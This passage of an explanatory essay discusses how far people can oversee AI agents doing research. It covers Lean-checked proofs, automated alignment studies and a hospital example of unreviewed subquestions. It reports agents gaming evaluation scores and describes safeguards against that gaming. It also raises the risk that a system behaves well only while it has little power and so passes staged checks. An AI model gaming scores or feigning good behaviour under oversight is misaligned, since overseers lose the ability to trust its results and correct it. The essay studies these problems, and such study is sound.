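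Some statements are also too long to check easily. An AI-written statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it. That is reasonable if most mistakes would make the theorem false, but a proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove. Readers can also misunderstand what a proof covers. Of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but anyone who heard that a paper came with checked code might have assumed so.

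### When a score replaces the question

Most questions have no exact statement that software can check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph shows a bus, but human judgement of others is systematically wrong. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, includes many tasks that people misjudge in this way. Researchers can't safely give an advanced system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they measure something else, such as its score on an honesty test.

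Two studies involving Anthropic show what agents can do once people have made that substitution. The first, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), began with the question of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers replaced it with a smaller one, in which a weak model stands in for people. The weak model labels examples, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, and a stronger model learns from those labels even though some are wrong. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

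Gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it learns from correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the best possible score is 80%, and a method reaches 75%, the method recovers 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.75.

People chose the problem, the models, the data and the score. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days they had recovered 0.97 of it, at a cost of about $18,000. The difference is very large, even considering that the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods.

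The researchers had also given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Agents did worse when given a detailed workflow, because it stopped them from running small tests before committing to an idea.

The results were much weaker outside the original task. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best worked on mathematics but lowered performance on code. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap. A single trial can't show that the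 other methods would fail too, but Anthropic warns that agents tend to exploit features of the models and data they are given. Agents also sometimes gamed the score, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

The 0.97 result therefore shows how well agents can do on one dataset with two small models. It provides little evidence about how people could supervise a more capable system, although that was the reason for the study. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

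In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner made it harder for agents to score well without a real improvement. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, the agents had to improve on three to five tests at once. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, whereas its ordinary average would be 60%. The researchers also kept one test hidden from the agents and rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

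The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a goal). They improved scores on the hidden test for all ten faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents were given only one test to improve scores on, the gains didn't generalise, so the choice of score mattered in practice.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people worked on. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests and let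 agents search for methods.

This approach also did better on a production model than the April study had. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Both figures cover only the ten faults, and the agents have nothing to improve if nobody has built a test for a fault. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

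### Subquestions that nobody reviewed

A long task breaks into smaller questions, which the agent usually writes. Suppose the hospital manager has thought carefully and asks the agent to reach patients who need treatment but aren't getting it. There are 1,000 such patients, though nobody knows this yet.

| Stage | What the agent works on | Untreated patients still covered |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | How can the hospital reach patients who need treatment and aren't getting it? | 1,000 |
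| Subquestion | Which patients are likely to miss their next appointment? | 600, because 400 have no appointment |
| Narrower subquestion | Which patients with an appointment have already missed two? | 300, because the other 300 have missed fewer |
| Action | Phone the patients on that list | 300 |

Each step is sensible, since patients who miss appointments do go untreated and past absences help predict future ones. If 240 of the 300 patients come in after the call, the agent can truthfully report that 80% of its calls worked, but 760 of the 1,000 patients are still untreated. The manager chose the goal and perhaps approved the calls, but never saw the two questions in between.

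Bowkis and colleagues find the same problem in safety research. Whoever tests a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the model's actions, even though the task looks clearly defined. A person who asks an agent only whether the model is honest leaves all these decisions to the agent.

Unreviewed subquestions do much less harm when software can check how they fit together. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude agents wrote a formal proof of the theorem in eleven days in August 2026. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the theorem's one-line statement. The agents wrote and proved the 29,511 theorems in the finished proof. Before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true, which caught several false ones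 early. A badly chosen statement could waste time, but it couldn't make the result wrong, because Lean accepts the final theorem only if every step follows. There is no comparable software check that a list of people to phone answers the manager's question.

The manager could ask the agent to report each subquestion and whom or what it leaves out. Most would need only a glance, but the first one in the table would stand out because it leaves out everyone without an appointment.

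### When to reopen the original question

An agent should go back to the person who set the question when it finds that they might not want the result even if it answered the question perfectly. If phone calls work less well than the manager hoped, that is only a disappointing answer. But if referral records show that 400 untreated patients have no appointment, even perfect attendance would not help them, and the manager should decide whether to change the task.

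An answer that comes too easily is another sign that the question may need rewording. In the discussion of Erdős's problem, Joseph Myers noted that when the literal statement is much easier than intended, mathematicians can reformulate it to keep the idea and rule out the easy argument. If missed appointments fell sharply because the agent had made booking harder, a manager could likewise ask how to reduce them without reducing the number of patients seen.

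The freedom to reopen a question also lets an agent swap a hard question for an easy one. Chen and colleagues guarded against a related problem by requiring each agent to describe its method before seeing any results. The software then froze the description so the agent couldn't rewrite its reasons afterwards. A hospital could freeze the question and the measure of success in the same way. The agent could still propose a change, but the manager would see the old version beside the new one.

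### Questions that overseers don't know to ask

Some alignment researchers doubt that people can oversee a more capable system by asking it questions, because they won't know which questions matter. Suppose an agent proposes moving the clinic's hours to weekday mornings. The manager asks about missed appointments and complaints, and the agent correctly says that missed appointments will fall and complaints won't rise. But missed appointments fall because people who can't leave work in the morning stop booking, and people who never book rarely complain. The agent's answers don't reveal this because the manager didn't ask whether anyone would stop booking.

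The manager could try a broader question, such as whether the hospital will be happy with the outcome. But the hospital may well be happy if it never notices the missing patients, so this question would fail too. A more capable system's plans may have more effects that people wouldn't notice.

Critics argue that asking the AI system which questions to ask raises the alignment problem again, because ranking questions by the value of information requires knowing which outcomes are better. An agent whose only goal is attendance, for example, would assign no value to asking who stopped booking. If an agent ranked the questions as people would want and reported the ranking honestly, it would already have much of what alignment is meant to provide.

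This argument is strong against treating the agent's list as complete, but weaker against using the list at all, because people can often recognise a good question they wouldn't have thought of. If the agent suggests asking who might stop booking, the manager can see at once that the question matters, but can't see whether the agent left out a more serious one.

Independent advisers could fill some of those gaps. The hospital could ask several models from different companies, along with nurses and patients, what the plan overlooks. Suppose each of three advisers misses an important question 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in only 2.7% of cases. But suppose a shared blind spot makes all three miss it in 20% of cases, and each independently misses it in 12.5% of the rest. Each adviser still misses it 30% of the time overall, but all three now miss it in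 about 20% of cases. Adding a fourth model with the same blind spot would barely help. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors because models have similar training data and methods, and because the people who review them share biases. A patient who works mornings may therefore be more useful to the hospital than another model, though there may be no such outsider for a system whose plans no person can follow.

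People can also favour questions whose answers they can check. The manager could ask how many bookings each neighbourhood will make in the next month, rather than whether the new hours are fair, and then compare the forecast with the records. That makes a false answer easier to catch, but the manager still has to think of asking about neighbourhoods. Breaking a hard question into checkable parts doesn't always work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will still need judgement, and that people then have to combine answers that may share the same error. Ten studies that each suggest a model is safe provide much less reassurance if all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption. In Lean, the parts combine by strict logic, so this difficulty doesn't arise.

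Committing in stages requires the least foresight. The hospital could try the new hours in one clinic for a month, keep the old timetable ready, and expand only after looking at who came. Someone might then notice that patients were missing, even if no one had predicted it. The April study benefited from a similar precaution, since before anyone relied on the method, the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 showed that it brought no clear gain.

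A small trial protects people only if the harm appears during the trial, stays small enough to repair, and would look much the same at full scale. A month may be too short to notice patients whose illness gets worse over a year. Chen and colleagues expect some faults in AI systems to appear only during work that lasts for days, so each test is slow. Bowkis and colleagues raise a more serious problem. Scientists in most fields correct their mistakes by trying again, but if people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe and deploy it, the first mistake could be catastrophic. A system that behaved well only while it had little power would pass every early stage.
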